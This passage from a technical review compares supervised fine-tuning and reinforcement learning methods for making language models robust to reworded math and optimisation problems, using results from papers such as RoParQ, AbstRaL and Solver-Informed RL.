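Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tried paraphrases in a later stage, fine-tuning models that could already follow instructions. The mathematical part uses multiple-choice questions from MathQA, about 5,000 for training and 1,071 for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question. Choi then selected questions for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably chose the right option in only one or two of the three wordings. In the training prompts, Choi told the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would still choose the same option. Choi did not use reinforcement learning.

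To measure consistency, Choi calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, then averaged this over all questions. The paper's score is $-\log_2 s$, where $s$ is that average, so a rise of one point means $s$ has halved. The table converts the scores back into percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on mathematics (%) | Average deviation between wordings (points) |
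|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama became more consistent but less accurate, which is a poor trade for most users. Its gain in consistency is also weak evidence, because the test contains only questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent. Only Qwen3-4B improved on both measures in mathematics, though all three models did on general-knowledge questions.

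Variety in training can also change which mistakes a model makes without reducing their number. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, fine-tuned three reasoning models to check solutions to simple equations. A standard solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 starts by subtracting 2x from both sides. An unusual one might double both sides first, which is valid but unnecessary. Before fine-tuning, the models accepted at least 92% of the valid standard solutions but rejected 76% to 85% of the valid unusual ones.

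The training set had 27,000 worked solutions, two-thirds of them with unusual steps. The table gives each model's accuracy in judging whether every step of a solution was valid, before and after SFT.

| Model | Standard solutions (%) | Unusual solutions (%) | Unusual solutions that were valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.2 → 82.1 | 54.1 → 69.4 | 24.4 → 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5 → 78.3 | 52.7 → 77.9 | 16.1 → 57.5 |
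| Phi-4-Reasoning | 96.1 → 73.0 | 63.4 → 61.0 | 14.7 → 97.5 |

Two-thirds of the test solutions contained an error, so a model that rejected everything would score 67%. Phi-4-Reasoning scored below 67% overall because it learned to accept valid unusual solutions but also accepted many faulty ones. A second version of the training, which used 4,000 examples with explanations by Gemini 3 Flash, raised Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on unusual solutions to 96.8% without hurting it on standard ones, but lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on unusual solutions to 41.9%. Later SFT on varied material can clearly help, but not reliably, and each result comes from a single run on a test with the same kinds of unusual steps as the training set.

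### A separate formulation model

Cao and colleagues also tried training formulation by itself. They fine-tuned Alibaba's released Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on stories paired with the original problems behind them. At test time, one of these models wrote out the problem contained in a story, and a separate solver worked from that text. The table gives the solver's average accuracy over the ContextMATH stories.

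| Solver | No formulator (%) | Untuned 8B formulator (%) | Untuned 14B formulator (%) | Tuned 8B formulator (%) | Tuned 14B formulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 48.9 | 53.4 | 20.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 21.8 | 24.6 |

With the untuned 14B formulator, the 14B solver lost only 1.5 points. Some loss is expected, because a solver given a faulty formulation cannot check it against the story when the result looks wrong.

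Fine-tuning the formulator made it far worse. The untuned Qwen3-14B formulated about 72% of the stories correctly in the earlier test. If the solver does equally well on correct formulations from either version and always fails on incorrect ones, the tuned version formulated only about 32% correctly.

Cao and colleagues report that the training was stable and showed no signs of overfitting, and they conclude that formulation is hard to learn from such pairs alone. One likely reason is that the pairs leave out the reasoning between a story and its problem. In the drone story, a solver must work out that the limit is 3⁶ and the divisor 3⁷ before writing either number down. A model that learns to write the problem immediately can't write out these deductions first. The loss function also weights every token equally, so a wrong exponent, which ruins the problem, may not raise the loss more than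 a harmless difference in phrasing.

### Rewarding the abstraction

In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) had more success with a related skill on easier problems. They trained models to solve GSM8K word problems with symbols in place of the numbers. If one person is 12 and another is 2 years older, the model replaces 12 with in0 and 2 with in1, and derives the second person's age as in0 + in1. An equation solver then puts the numbers back. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the GSM8K solutions in this form, and the researchers kept only those that still led to the right answer.

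Training began with SFT on the rewritten solutions and continued with GRPO, using two rewards. One was for an abstraction that gave the correct answer once the numbers were back in place. The other gave partial credit for being close to the reference abstraction:

$$r = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{d}{\ell}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one abstraction into the other, and $\ell$ is the length of the longer one. If the reference has five symbols and the model writes a minus sign instead of a plus, it still earns 80% of this reward.

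Gao and colleagues tested the models on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. "Prompting" means the model received eight worked examples but no further training.

| Model and training | Original (%) | Rephrased (%) | Irrelevant condition added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, prompting | 42.4 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
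| 0.5B, RL on ordinary GSM8K data | 38.0 | 40.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.5B, SFT on abstractions | 35.7 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| 0.5B, same SFT, then RL with the answer reward | 38.8 | 40.0 | 31.3 |
| 0.5B, same SFT, then RL with both rewards | 46.7 | 46.3 | 36.5 |
| 7B, prompting | 91.8 | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| 7B, RL on ordinary GSM8K data | 93.4 | 90.4 | 81.5 |
| 7B, SFT on abstractions | 82.3 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| 7B, same SFT, then RL with the answer reward | 85.9 | 82.3 | 78.1 |
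| 7B, same SFT, then RL with both rewards | 89.2 | 89.9 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning after SFT raised accuracy on the rephrased problems by 14.0 points for the small model and 9.9 points for the large one, and both gains were larger than those on the original problems. Reinforcement learning after a supervised stage can therefore reduce the relative drop in accuracy on reworded problems.

But much of this gain only recovered accuracy lost during SFT. SFT on abstractions had cut the 7B model's accuracy on rephrased problems from 90.5% to 80.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 89.9%. The 0.5B model ended above its original accuracy, by 2.7 points on rephrased problems and 13.8 points on problems with an irrelevant condition. The method seems most useful for small models and for problems with distracting details.

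Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's accuracy on rephrased problems by 9.9 points when it rewarded both the abstraction and the answer, but by only 2.3 points when it rewarded the answer alone. Reinforcement learning on ordinary GSM8K data raised the 7B model's accuracy on the original problems by 1.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the rephrased ones. This resembles the pattern Cao and colleagues describe, although the same training added 5.2 points on problems with an irrelevant condition.

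The 7B model also became less sensitive to changed names and numbers on GSM-Symbolic, where its relative drop in accuracy shrank from 7.7% to 0.9%. The absolute drop shrank by 6.5 points, but only 2.5 of these came from higher accuracy on the variants. The other 4 came from accuracy on the original problems falling from 95% to 91%.

In another experiment relevant to the failed formulation model, Gao and colleagues used SFT and the same reinforcement learning to train the 7B model to write the abstraction directly, without first working towards it in ordinary language. Its accuracy on rephrased problems was only 69.4%. This supports the idea that a model needs to reason before it writes down the mathematics, regardless of the training method.

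### Using a solver to check the formulation

Optimisation modelling is the existing use of reinforcement learning that comes closest to training formulation itself. The model reads a description of a practical problem, such as scheduling deliveries at the lowest cost. It defines the variables, the constraints and the quantity to minimise or maximise, then writes code for them. A separate program, called a solver, finds the best solution. Because the solver does the calculations, a wrong result usually points to an error in the formulation or the code.

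Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and went straight to reinforcement learning, with no SFT on optimisation problems. A language model generated the training problems from a set of examples and answered each one in ten different roles. To choose the reference answer, the researchers scored each response by how many roles agreed with it:

$$S = \sqrt{n_O} + \sqrt{n_D} + \sqrt{n_B} + \sqrt{n_I}.$$

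The four counts are the numbers of roles with the same optimal value, the same choice between maximising and minimising, the same number of yes-or-no variables and the same number of other whole-number variables. The last three counts help to detect cases where roles reach the same value from different formulations. The researchers then discarded problems that a 32B Qwen model solved in at least eight of ten attempts. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, kept only the stories that their 32B model solved, so they may have trained on easier formulations.

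The reward had components for the correct format, code that ran and the correct optimal value. In a second phase, a correct answer earned a bonus if the formulation used advanced techniques. The table compares the starting model, the model after reinforcement learning, and OptMATH-Qwen2.5-7B, which another group trained by SFT on its own optimisation data.

| Test | Starting model (%) | After RL (%) | Other group's SFT model (%) |
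|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 65.7 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| MAMO Easy | 81.9 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| MAMO Complex | 17.1 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| IndustryOR | 19.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| OptMATH | 4.1 | 29.0 | 24.4 |

The average rose from 38% to 62%, compared with 55% for the SFT model. The comparison is rough, because the starting model's scores come from a separate experiment and the SFT model learned from different problems. Some of the gain may come from learning to write code that runs. Still, the 45-point rise on MAMO Complex is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to turn practical descriptions into mathematics when the reward depends on it. The tests don't pair each description with an abstract version of the same problem, so they can't be used to measure the relative drop.

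Even after training, the model had difficulty formulating problems. On MAMO Complex, 97% of its programs ran but only 62% gave the right value. Chen and colleagues normally penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy when it wrote the formulation and the code, but not while it reasoned. Without any penalty, the share of OptMATH programs that ran fell from 88% to 73%, and the model could introduce irrelevant constraints from the background of the story. The distracting details in the CS stories could cause the same mistake.

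Two more recent papers use similar rewards. *PEARL* (2026) combines rewards for the correct format and for an objective value within 0.001 of the reference. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) uses GRPO and gives credit for the answer only when the complete program produces the correct outcome. These rewards are easy to check, but a faulty formulation can still earn them. If a model omits a storage limit that the best plan never reaches, the optimal value stays the same and the model earns the full reward. Rewards for math word problems with a single final answer have the same weakness.

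### Reinforcement learning on several wordings

Reworded problems are easy to use in reinforcement learning when the answer stays the same, because the same checker can grade every version. *Harder Is Better* (2026) uses GRPO to train models for competition-style reasoning on reformulated questions that keep their original answers. It mainly aims to improve mathematical reasoning through harder questions, rather than to make a model equally good at every wording.

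Training can also reward consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a version of GRPO for systems that look up documents before answering. The model answers several paraphrases of a question and gets a higher reward when its answers are similar. The method can also reward accuracy, but it can be used without known correct answers. In mathematics, leaving out the accuracy reward would be risky because the model would be rewarded for giving the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

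That method calculates advantages over the whole set of paraphrases. Doing the same with correctness rewards would change what a model learns from the story version of a problem. Suppose the model solves the original in all four attempts and the story in none of four. If each version has its own group, every advantage is zero. If all eight attempts are in one group, the correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and the failed ones −1, so the model at least learns to avoid the readings of the story that led to failure.

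But if the model solves the story once in four attempts, separate groups work better. That one success has an advantage of +1.73, compared with +0.77 in a shared group, where attempts at the original problem raise the average. A developer might therefore use shared groups only for stories that the model never solves.

Researchers could use Cao and colleagues' 50,000 pairs to test directly why later reinforcement learning adds little on stories. They could train three copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO for the same number of steps, one on the original problems, one on the stories and one on a mixture. If the relative drop grew only after training on the originals, the choice of problems would be the likely cause. If it grew by as much in all three runs, the training method or the greater difficulty of the newly solved problems would be a better explanation.
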